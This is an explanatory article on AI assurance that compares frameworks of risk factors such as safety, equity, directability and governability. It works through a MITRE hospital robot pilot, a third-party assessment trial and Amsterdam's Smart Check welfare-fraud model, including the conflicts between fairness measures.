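# How AI assurance weighs safety, security, equity and other risk factors in different uses

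## The nine factors and what assurance means

AI assurance is the work of finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system over its whole life, so that people have good reason to rely on it. The term comes from accountancy, where an outside auditor checks a company's books and reports how far investors can trust them. It later spread to quality management and computer security. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring a system's performance and effects, evaluating the results against agreed benchmarks, and communicating them to the people who need to know whether they can trust the system.

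MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, has published two definitions of assurance. MITRE (2023) described it as a process that gives "justified confidence" that a system will operate effectively, at a level of risk its stakeholders accept. Stakeholders include the people a system affects as well as those who build, buy and use it. In *AI Assurance*, a MITRE paper, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) emphasised the work of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, so that it operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders. Both definitions require the system to be effective, so a harmless system that does its job badly also fails. Robbins and colleagues count minor faults that affect only usefulness among the risks to manage.

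### Testing, legal compliance and the assurance case

Testing a model is a smaller task than assurance. The tester gives the model a fixed set of inputs, counts the errors and reports a score. That score may not hold where people use the model, as a case from MITRE's laboratory shows. A company had built AI into a microscope to make cancer diagnosis faster and more accurate. MITRE (2024) wrote software that altered the images as real use can, by changing the focus and lighting and adding colour fringes from the lens and a dark halo around the edge. Under these conditions the system had problems identifying cells that might be cancerous, and MITRE suggested that the company refine it before any clinic used it.

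A test on clean images would not have revealed this. Robbins and colleagues advise evaluators to test each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with its users and in its working surroundings. This testing is only one of the four steps in their process. The others cover which risks to test and what the organisation does about the results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that few existing evaluation methods cover both how a team designed, built and deployed a system and what the system then produces.

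Checking legal compliance is also only part of assurance. The UK government lists compliance audits alongside risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audits, conformity assessment (showing that a product meets set requirements before it goes on sale) and formal verification (often a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification). A compliance auditor starts from existing rules, but an assurance team also has to look for harms that no rule mentions. For example, a company could obey every regulation on medical devices and still sell a microscope that fails when the lamp fades, if no regulation covers lamps.

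An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated context of use. It consists of explicit claims, evidence for them, and reasoning that shows why the evidence is enough. Engineers of safety-critical software write assurance cases, and MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) proposes that regulators require one before deployment, arguing that good practice, standards and testing are necessary but insufficient.

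In such a case for the microscope, the claim might be that in one named laboratory, on slides in focus and under normal light, the system misses fewer than 2 in 100 cancerous samples. If it gets through 150 cancerous samples without a miss, that is fair evidence, because a system with a true miss rate of 2 in 100 would do so only about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). But the result doesn't support the claim if the 150 samples came from a different laboratory with better lamps. The case must therefore cover why the test samples resemble the ones the system will examine in use, and what happens when they no longer do. For machine learning, MITRE suggests describing the range of inputs over which performance should hold and adding a mechanism that detects departures from it and raises an alert. A sensor that detects dim images would then be part of the case. Building a case that covers several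 factors at once is harder and belongs with the methods for choosing between them.

### Where the list of nine comes from

There is no official list of the factors an assurance case might address. The nine used here come from MITRE's response of 9 June 2023 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold the makers and users of AI to account. MITRE wrote that considerations "can include, but are not limited to" safety, security, equity, reliability, interpretability, robustness, directability, privacy and governability. The sentence listing these factors does not define or rank them.

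MITRE itself did not consistently use the nine factors. Its paper on AI security, from the same month, lists eight in the same order, without directability. In June 2024, Robbins and colleagues named seven: safety, security, privacy, interpretability, equity, governability and accountability. This list omits reliability, robustness and directability, and adds accountability. Two months later, MITRE showed slides with seven "risk groups", which included reliability and robustness again but left out governability and accountability.

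Safety, security, equity, interpretability and privacy appear in all four versions of the list. The other four factors, which appear in only some versions, concern either how well performance holds up (reliability, robustness) or who has control (directability, governability). An author may omit these factors because they see steady performance as a condition of everything else and control as a way of managing risks. The June 2023 list is useful because it is the longest version and includes all four of these factors.

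### The nine factors defined

The quantities and failures in this table are illustrations, and each quantity captures only part of its factor.

| Factor | Meaning | One measurable quantity | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment | Injuries per 1,000 hours of operation | A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian |
| Security | Protection of the system and its data against deliberate attack or unauthorised use | Share of trial attacks that succeed | A forged driving licence passes an automatic check |
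| Equity | Absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats or affects groups of people | Gap between two groups' rates of wrongful rejection | A face check at an airport turns away members of one group more often |
| Reliability | Performing as required, for a stated time, under the conditions the system was designed for | Average hours between failures | A robot gets lost on its usual route |
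| Interpretability | The degree to which people can understand what an output means and why the system produced it | Share of users who can state correctly what a score means | A bank clerk cannot tell a customer why the system refused a loan |
| Robustness | Keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, by chance or by design | Loss of accuracy when the light is dim | A number-plate reader fails in snow |
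| Directability | The ability of the people working with a system to influence what it does while it runs | Seconds from a command to the change in behaviour | A robot vacuum cleaner ignores the pause button |
| Privacy | Protection of people against improper collection, inference, use or disclosure of information about them | Share of training records that an outsider can reconstruct | A shop's chatbot shows one customer another's address |
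| Governability | The ability of responsible organisations and authorities to oversee, limit, correct and stop a system | Hours from an order to withdraw the system until the last copy stops | A company finds a fault but does not know which branches still run the faulty version |

Some of these factors are easier to measure than others. A laboratory can measure how quickly a pause button works in an afternoon, but it can hardly find out in advance whether a regulator would act on a warning, which is a large part of governability. In the playbook for its risk framework, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure. Without that record, readers may assume that an unmeasured risk does not exist.

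### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Reliability and robustness both concern steady performance, but under different conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, uses international standards to define reliability as performing without failure for a given time "under given conditions" and robustness as keeping up the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A microscope that reads well-lit slides correctly every day for a year but fails when the lamp fades is reliable but not robust. A system can also be robust without being reliable, such as a camera system that copes with fog, rain and glare but crashes twice a day in any weather.

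Safety concerns harm from any cause, including accidents such as a robot falling down the stairs. Security concerns attacks, which may not hurt anyone, as when a thief copies a company's model. The two also require different evidence. The frequency of past accidents is some guide to future ones if conditions stay the same, but past attacks are a poorer guide because attackers look for whatever the defenders have overlooked. Safety and security can also conflict. An electric door lock is safer in a fire if it opens when the power fails, but more secure against burglars if it stays shut.

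Directability is control by the person working with the system, such as a nurse who sends a robot to another room or an analyst who tells a program to ignore a faulty source. Governability is control by institutions, such as a hospital board that suspends the robot or a regulator that orders a recall. A nurse may need the robot to stop within a second, while a board may take weeks to act and has to reach every copy of the system.

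Directability, the least familiar word on the list, comes from research on teamwork between people and robots. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) aimed to make robots behave less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like teammates. It argues that people and robots who depend on each other must be able to observe each other's state, predict each other's actions and direct each other's behaviour. Directing includes giving commands and assigning tasks, but also gentler influences such as suggestions and warnings. The paper uses the example of a blind person with a guide dog to show how relying on a capable partner creates a need to direct it. The dog leads because the person cannot see, and the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go, which they did not need before they had the dog.

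Johnson and colleagues credit the idea of directability to a 2004 article by Gary Klein and colleagues on making automation a "team player", and to a 2006 paper by Katia Sycara and Gita Sukthankar. They treated directability as two-way, since a robot might also steer a person, for instance with a warning. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) has a similar two-way definition. Assurance work has mostly considered only the person's influence over the machine. Johnson and colleagues also advised designers to provide enough directability to support the joint task rather than as much as possible. For example, a robot that stops for instructions at every corner would be of little help to a nurse.

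### How other lists divide the same ground

NIST's 2023 framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be safe; protective of privacy; fair, with harmful bias kept in check; explainable and interpretable; valid and reliable; accountable and transparent; and secure and resilient. "Valid" means that objective evidence confirms the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST is now revising the framework.

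The U.S. Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is unusually concrete because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The department now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped "equitable AI" from the department's idea of responsible AI in January 2026.

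The most thorough attempt to organize such lists is also MITRE's. In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) identified about 50 documents with such schemes and drew mainly on the ten most comprehensive. They found that terms varied between frameworks and that some definitions were circular. Their own map has 11 categories and 66 "specific assurance needs".

| MITRE's factor | NIST | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Ward and colleagues |
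|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe | Part of "reliable" | Category |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Part of "reliable" | Category |
| Equity | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equitable | Category |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | Reliable | Need, under three categories |
| Interpretability | Explainable and interpretable | Close to "traceable" | Category |
| Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | Not named | Need, under "effective" |
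| Directability | Human intervention, under "safe" | Close to "governable" | "Support human control", under "human empowered" |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Not named | Category |
| Governability | Close to "accountable and transparent" | Governable, including an off switch | Category |

Frameworks place the ability to shut a system down under different factors. The Defense Department's principles include it in "governable", while NIST discusses it under "safe". Ward and colleagues define "governable" only as a framework of policies, rules and processes for oversight. They put the power to take over a system's decisions under "support human control", a need they derived partly from the work of Johnson and colleagues. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the department's terms with NIST's draft and concluded that the department could drop "governable"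 because NIST's "safe" and "accuracy" covered it. CSET also noticed that robustness was missing from the department's list, an odd gap for an organisation whose opponents will try to create conditions its systems were not designed to handle.

Some needs appear more than once in Ward and colleagues' map. "Reliable" appears under three categories and is defined differently in each: repeatable processes and reproducible outcomes under "integrity enabled", consistent performance under "effective", and consistently low potential for harm under "safe". "Resilient" also appears in three places, and "transparent" in seven. Counting each name once reduces the 66 needs to about 50. The repetition is deliberate, and it makes the map more accurate because reliable behaviour contributes to several things that people want from a system.

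An assessor therefore cannot treat the nine factors as independent. Suppose a hospital robot fails on reliability in 1 visit out of 100 and on safety in 1 out of 100. If the failures were independent, both would occur together in 1 visit out of 10,000. If one faulty camera causes both, they occur together in 1 visit out of 100. Adding up separate scores can also mislead, because a high score for security can hide a low one for equity. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest characteristic.

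### Four relations between factors

One factor can be a precondition of another. NIST depicts "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. For example, if a car's automatic emergency brake works only on some days, the car is not safe in the situations the brake is meant for. But the precondition applies to a particular function. A robot lawnmower that stops at the slightest fault is unreliable at cutting grass but quite safe, provided it stops reliably.

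In a weaker relation, one factor supports another by making it easier to achieve without being necessary for it. NIST observes that people can more easily debug, monitor, document and audit a system whose workings they can explain. Interpretability therefore supports governability. For example, an official will find a fault in a benefits program sooner if they can see that it refused an applicant because of an old address. But interpretability is not necessary for governability, because the official's office could withdraw a program that nobody understands.

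Two factors overlap when a single event or feature counts under both. If a thief copies a hospital's patient records, both security and privacy have failed. Ward and colleagues accordingly place confidentiality under both "secure", where they mean company secrets, and "private", where they mean personal privacy. The overlap is only partial, since a hospital that sells the records without its patients' consent violates their privacy even though no intruder is involved.

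Finally, there is a trade-off between factors when, among the available options, improving one worsens another. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that lower accuracy where data are sparse, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. For instance, a statistician may add a random number between −5 and 5 to every published count, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. This hardly changes a count of 10,000, but it can turn a count of 8 into 3 or 13. Although every count is treated the same way, the figures for the smallest groups become the least accurate. NIST adds that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, since that depends on the values at stake.

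The same two factors can align in one situation and conflict in another. Security supports safety when it keeps strangers away from the controls of an insulin pump, but conflicts with safety when a password prompt delays the nurse who has to change the dose.

### Why the use decides which factors matter

An assessor cannot act on a list of factors until somebody describes the context of use: the task, the users, the people affected, the surroundings and the decision that the output informs. CSET gives the example of a 1% error rate, which has different consequences in a system that recommends supplies than in a lethal weapon. In 2023 a Commerce Department agency asked how far goals such as privacy, safety and freedom from discrimination trade off against one another. MITRE replied that nobody could decide this properly without knowing the intended use and the category of operation. It proposed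 three categories: AI as a component of an engineered system, AI as an aid to people, and AI that operates autonomously under its own agency. The same image model for detecting tumours could be used in all three.

When the model is a component, other software uses its output and no person looks at each result. For example, the model might be part of a scanner and trigger a second image whenever the first is too blurred to show a tumour. MITRE's own examples are face recognition in uploaded photographs and the allocation of capacity in mobile networks. Reliability, robustness and security matter most in this use, because an attacker can tamper with the training data or craft an input that misleads the model, and nobody is watching for it. MITRE also cites a lesson from safety-critical software that accidents in complex systems are much more likely to come from bad interactions between components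 than from the failure of a single one. A good test score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole scanner is safe.

When the model is used as an aid, it marks suspicious spots and a radiologist decides. Interpretability then matters a great deal, as does the radiologist's sense of how often the model errs. When MITRE assessed systems that check identity documents, it found a risk that staff would misjudge the automatic check's reliability and so rely on it too much or hardly use it. Making the model more accurate does not by itself fix this. In 2023 MITRE was at least as worried about people with bad intentions, who can use the same kind of help to work faster and on a larger scale. It proposed better audit trails and penalties for the people responsible.

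As an autonomous agent, the system would read the scan and then book the biopsy or send the patient home. MITRE's example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, a program that split a user's goal into smaller tasks and carried them out over the internet. It was simple compared with the agents of 2026. No person checks an agent's output before it takes effect, so directability and governability matter a great deal, but they are also hard to achieve. The National Academies' glossary uses "on-the-loop control" for the oversight of systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs. The overseer can at most switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. The glossary also describes the "automation conundrum", in which people lose the awareness they need to take over as automation becomes more reliable and robust. Reliability and robustness, both on MITRE's list,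 therefore work against the human control that a third factor requires.

In its playbook, NIST asks organisations to start by describing the context, which may include the system's purpose, its setting, its users and their expectations, legal requirements and possible harms. The tumour model therefore needs three descriptions and three assurance cases, even though the model is the same each time.

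## A hospital robot and the steps of an assurance process

MITRE tried out its assurance process on five systems: a tool for searching policies, a program that recommends courses of action, the cancer microscope, a biometric system and a mobile hospital robot. Robbins and colleagues describe the robot in the most detail. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and installed its own software to steer it and measure vital signs, such as pulse. The robot takes these measurements with a camera, without touching the patient. Its tasks are either assigned by a clinician or scheduled. It drives to the patient's room, checks who the patient is, takes the measurements, files them in the medical record and returns to its starting point. According to MITRE (2024), giving robots such routine work would let staff concentrate on harder tasks such as diagnosis and surgery.

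### Four steps and a plan

A team completes four steps before deployment and repeats them until the system reaches the level of assurance it needs.

| Step | What the team starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The problem, the proposed system and its surroundings, foreseeable misuse, known faults of similar systems | A work plan, a description of the system, requirements that someone can test |
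| Characterise and prioritise risks | The needs, details of the design, expert judgement, early trials | Rough estimates of how severe and how likely each risk is, and an order of priority |
| Evaluate risks | The ranked risks and a test plan | Test results and a completed risk assessment |
| Manage risks | The evaluated risks and the level of risk that stakeholders accept | Design changes, rules for use, procedures for upkeep, a record of the residual risk |

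The results go into an assurance plan, which is kept throughout the system's life. Part of the plan covers the assurance activities, their deadlines and resources, the people who carry out and approve the work, and the organisation's policies on AI. Another part describes the system, its intended uses, its requirements and its risks. The rest sets out how, after launch, staff share information, keep track of software versions, approve changes, handle reported problems, and monitor and test the system.

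Evaluation can start early in development, when a team can show people a paper mock-up to find out what might go wrong and leave exact measurement until later. Robbins and colleagues also want teams to rank risks by their effect on the task. The general faults of a widely used model may be well known even though nobody has yet studied how those faults would affect a particular hospital.

The discovery step for the robot turned up needs that differ from conventional safety requirements. Patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so it should not waste their time. Staff would soon stop using a robot that kept a nurse waiting ten minutes at every bed, even if it never hurt anyone.

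### The misidentified patient and the lost robot

The team dismissed many risks as unimportant and focused on two hazards, meaning situations that can lead to harm. The robot might mistake one patient for another, or it might get lost.

If the robot measures Mrs Brown and files the results under Mrs Green, a doctor may treat Mrs Green for a problem she does not have and miss the one Mrs Brown does have. MITRE designed the software so that such a mix-up could happen only after a series of unlikely, independent failures. The robot uses several of the checks that hospital staff use, such as reading the wristband and confirming the name and date of birth.

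Suppose each of these three checks would accept a wrong patient 1 time in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three accept a wrong patient 1 time in a million. But a confused patient may say yes to any name and any date of birth. If that is why the two spoken checks fail, they fail together, and the robot accepts a wrong patient 1 time in 10,000.

Independence also reduces the number of trials needed. A team would need about 3 million trials without an error to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the robot accepts fewer than 1 wrong patient in a million. Showing that a single check fails less than 1 time in 100 takes about 300 such trials, or 900 for all three checks. The case for the robot then depends on the argument that the checks are independent, which testing each check alone cannot confirm.

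Getting lost usually does less harm. It delays a patient's assessment and treatment or wastes people's time, but MITRE expected it to happen often. The team added a separate positioning system, "essentially indoor GPS", to check the robot's own estimate of its position. Robbins and colleagues present this as a way to limit the harm once the robot is lost, whereas MITRE's slides describe extra software that helps it navigate correctly. Better navigation makes the robot get lost less often, while an independent check lets it notice sooner that it is lost and stop or call for help.

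The added parts could fail too. Robbins and colleagues report new failure modes but do not name them. Possible examples include a wristband under a blanket, a transmitter without power, or two position estimates that disagree when neither is obviously wrong. The team used failure trees, which trace how faults lead to an outcome, to plan how such failures could end without harm. For instance, the robot might leave without taking a measurement when it cannot confirm who the patient is.

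Even a failure that doesn't lead to wrong treatment can delay care. Suppose each of the three checks rejects the right patient 2 times in 100. If the patient must pass all three, about 6 visits in 100 fail (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06). The patient then has to wait for a nurse to make the visit, the same harm a lost robot causes. Stricter identity checks therefore protect patients from wrong treatment but cause more delays.

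After changing the design, the team repeated the process for the completed robot and found 58 risks relevant to its assurance. Robbins and colleagues give no count for the first round, so it is unclear whether the changes raised or lowered the total. A count would be a poor measure of danger anyway, since a smudged wristband and a fatal mix-up each count as one risk. The team tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then ran tests on the robot itself and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although better versions of some components could make harmful failures even rarer.

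### Which factors the two hazards touch

Neither hazard falls under a single factor. The mapping in this table is the author's own, not MITRE's.

| Factor | Misidentified patient | Lost robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A patient receives the wrong treatment | A patient receives treatment late |
| Security | Someone swaps two wristbands on purpose | Someone jams the positioning signal |
| Equity | Spoken checks fail more often for patients who speak another language | Little effect, unless some wards have a worse signal |
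| Reliability | A check fails under ordinary conditions | The robot loses its position on an ordinary day |
| Interpretability | The record does not show which checks the patient passed | Staff cannot tell that the robot is lost |
| Robustness | A smudged wristband defeats the scanner | Moved furniture confuses the robot |
| Directability | A nurse who sees the mistake cannot stop the entry | A nurse cannot send the robot back |
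| Privacy | One patient's readings appear in another's record | The robot takes its camera into the wrong room |
| Governability | The hospital cannot trace the other affected records | Little effect, unless nobody reports the delays |

Safety and privacy describe the harm, and equity concerns who suffers it. Security, reliability and robustness concern how the problem starts. The other three affect how soon somebody notices the problem and fixes it. A team that looked only at safety would find the wrong treatment but might overlook the missing log that would have let the hospital correct the other records.

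### How interviewers draw out needs

MITRE's laboratory starts an investigation by interviewing the client who brings it a system. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) provides a script for the interview, which takes about six hours, usually spread over two days. The script has four phases: Understand, Identify, Discover and Prioritize.

In the Understand phase, the interviewers ask what problem the system should solve, how it works in three to six steps, where people come into contact with it and what would happen if everything went right. They repeat the answers in the client's own words so that the client can correct them.

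In the Identify phase, the client names present concerns, concerns already dealt with and problems that might appear as use of the system grows. The interviewers also record where each present concern comes from. The client may have seen the problem personally or learned of it from research, or may be following a policy, a superior's order or habit. Recording the source helps a team tell concerns backed by evidence from those that people have simply inherited.

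In the Discover phase, the interviewers go through the 11 categories in Ward and colleagues' map of assurance needs one by one. They may also show the client up to three similar past cases. A client who had thought only about collisions and mixed-up records would now have to consider, under "private", whether patients have agreed to the robot's camera.

In the Prioritize phase, the client cuts the list to about six needs and describes the worst credible result of neglecting each one. The client rates how severe and how likely that result is, and the interviewers use a NIST table to convert the two ratings into a level of risk. The client also states what level of risk is acceptable. In a sample entry, a result rated low in likelihood and very high in severity counts as a moderate risk. Because the imaginary client accepts only a low risk, that need moves up the list. The interviewers then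 ask how the ratings would change once the system is in regular use. Their report sets out the priorities and recommendations and guides the testing that follows.

The client can rate likelihood per use or per year, and the choice can change the rating a great deal. A robot that makes 50 visits a day and mixes up patients once in 1,500 visits would have a "very low" likelihood of a mix-up per use but a "high" likelihood per year, since it would make about 12 mix-ups annually. Ward and colleagues warn that risk levels from the two scales are not directly comparable, and that the level a client finds acceptable may also depend on the scale.

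A more basic problem is that the laboratory's client answers the questions. The client may invite others who know about the concerns, and the interviewers ask whether end users might see things differently, but the script does not require a patient or nurse to be present. A manager may therefore have to guess how a patient would feel about being alone with a robot at night.

### One harm, several causes

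Robbins and colleagues concluded from the pilots that one harm can have several causes, one cause can lead to several harms, and the paths between them may differ in likelihood and severity. For example, MITRE's review of systems that check identity documents found three weaknesses that could each lead a system to accept the wrong person: poor pictures, face matching that works less well for some groups, and false data in documents. For uses where security matters most, MITRE suggested looking documents up in an online database, which would help against false data but not against poor pictures. Poor face matching can also cause a second harm, which is that the system turns away the rightful holder of a passport.

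Suppose that 100 of the robot's visits a month run late, 60 because it gets lost and 40 because an identity check fails. A perfect positioning system would still leave 40 late visits, and an extra identity check could cause more. A team that treats each hazard separately can therefore report success on both while patients are still waiting for late visits.

The pilots also showed that some problems have no ready-made measurement. In one pilot, the system's outputs were less valid because the designers had not captured enough specialist knowledge about the task, a fault that a standard benchmark would probably not reveal. Robbins and colleagues found that a team can stop after any step and still learn something useful. Even the report from the discovery step can help developers deal with problems early.

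### How much the robot pilot proves

The pilot is good evidence that the process can change a design, but much weaker evidence that the process keeps a robot safe in daily use. The robot was a prototype, and MITRE did not put into practice the part of the plan that covers life after launch. For example, the plan requires staff to review every change to the system and run automatic tests before making it. The pilot did not test whether a busy hospital would follow that rule, or whether its monitoring would catch a fault that appeared after a year.

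Outsiders can also do little to check MITRE's claim that the risks were adequately controlled, because neither the paper nor the slides list the 58 risks or give error rates. MITRE devised the process, wrote the robot's software and judged the result. It had no robot built without the process to compare against, and ordinary good engineering might have led to the same wristband check.

### A trial by outsiders

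Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for assessors outside the team behind the system. The assessors first identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, those who put the system into use, end users and the communities it affects. They interview these people about every stage, from the original reason for building the system to its monitoring, and collect the data, code, models and documents. They then grade both how the team worked and the results of that work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The wording of the overall verdict comes from financial auditing, and the lowest grade is for cases where the assessors could not get enough access to judge.

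The researchers tried this on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool the firm had used to label business documents and had since retired. They interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing resources, which a public agency was still testing. They also asked two experts from the financial industry what they thought of the framework.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had started the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the future users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected later outcomes but had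 no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the project in turn, and knowledge had been lost. Kim and colleagues concluded that outsiders can do the most good at the very beginning, when an organisation can still easily drop a bad idea.

Both experts thought the framework was sound and usable, but two opinions are weak evidence. The interviews about the document tool also helped shape the grading scale, so that tool was not an independent test of the scale. More seriously, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. One housing employee struggled with the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. The trial therefore tested the interviews far better than the assessment of results. MITRE's team was judging its own robot and could examine every part of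 it. The Carnegie Mellon team was independent but saw much less of the systems it assessed.

Both insiders and outsiders struggle with the resources that assurance requires. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon trial suggested reserving the full process for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. NIH (2026), the US government's medical research agency, ran its own pilots with MITRE and found that researchers often built assurance tools from scratch because they had no standard ones. It recommended a shared laboratory that would supply researchers with tests, benchmarks and guidance.

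## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and conflicts within equity

A trade-off can also arise within a single factor. Equity is the clearest case, because there are several reasonable ways to measure equal treatment, and a system that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. City staff began designing it in 2019, tested it on live applications in 2023 and shelved it that November.

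Outsiders could examine Smart Check far more closely than the Carnegie Mellon assessors could examine their two systems. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data, and the city complied at once. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real records and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

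### How the model scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for welfare and can send suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. A mistaken referral intrudes on an innocent applicant and may delay money they need. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by three journalists who investigated the project. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more real errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

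Smart Check used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin. The model turned the 15 data points into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56, but it could not reject anybody. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a review in which one enforcement employee checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and an employee of a different department decided on the benefit.

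The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It gives each data point its own curve, which anyone can plot and which converts a value (say, three addresses) into points for or against an investigation. The model adds up the points, in some versions with extra points for pairs of data points, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). It learns the curves through "boosting", which starts with flat curves and adjusts them over thousands of rounds. Each round takes one data point, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of that correction to the data point's curve.

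Suppose an applicant gets 0.5 points for assets, 0.3 for addresses, −0.4 for an earlier benefit and nothing for the rest. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the application would pass. A caseworker could explain this to the applicant, but that wouldn't establish whether several addresses are a good reason to suspect anyone.

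The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its own methods, shows two weaknesses in these data. First, the city admitted that its staff had needed subjective judgement to label a case "investigation-worthy". Second, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with in practice.

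### Approval from experts, refusal from recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved, but the Participation Council objected. The council's 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to end the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

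The city went ahead, and its elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

### Three measures of equity, and the one the city chose

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can a decision not to flag. Every common measure of equity compares how often these outcomes occur in different groups.

Equal selection rates mean that the model flags the same share of each group. The case for this measure is that an investigation is a burden even when it finds nothing. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, notes that a check based on risk profiling counts as a disadvantage in a legal test for discrimination even if no penalty follows.

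Equal false-positive rates mean that the model flags the same share of each group among people whose applications are in order, so an honest applicant runs the same risk of being flagged whichever group they belong to. Equal precision means that the same share of flagged people in each group needs investigating. If precision differs, an investigator has reason to take a flag more seriously for one group than for another.

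Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose a fourth measure, the false-positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The city can calculate this share after investigating only the people the model flagged. To calculate a false-positive rate, it must also know how many of the people the model did not flag had their applications in order. Weerts points out that fraud departments usually know this only for people they have checked, so they cannot estimate the rate reliably without further assumptions. The two measures are nearly equal when few applications need investigating. If 5 in 100 applicants need investigating, a false-positive share of 9.5% corresponds to a false-positive rate of 10%.

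The choice of measure mattered. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | Dutch |
| False-positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their files were much more likely than Dutch applicants in the same position to face an investigation. But the model's flags were wrong 40% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33% of the time for non-Dutch applicants. Judged by precision, the share of flags that are correct, the model could therefore be called biased against Dutch people. The city rejected precision as its measure of fairness because it thought precision reflected the model's efficiency more than the harm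 to vulnerable groups.

These percentages also imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. Rates that high suggest the figures come mostly from cases caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious.

### Why the measures conflict

When the share of people who need investigating differs between groups, a model cannot in general make all its errors equal. Call this share the true rate, p. In a group of N people, pN need investigating. The model misses a share FNR of them (the false-negative rate) and so rightly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N. If its precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), then for every person rightly flagged it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people whose applications are in order gives the false-positive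 rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them. Whenever the true rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too. Suppose that precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.4 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need investigating | 300 | 100 |
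| Rightly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Applications in order | 700 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 120/700 ≈ 17% | 40/900 ≈ 4% |

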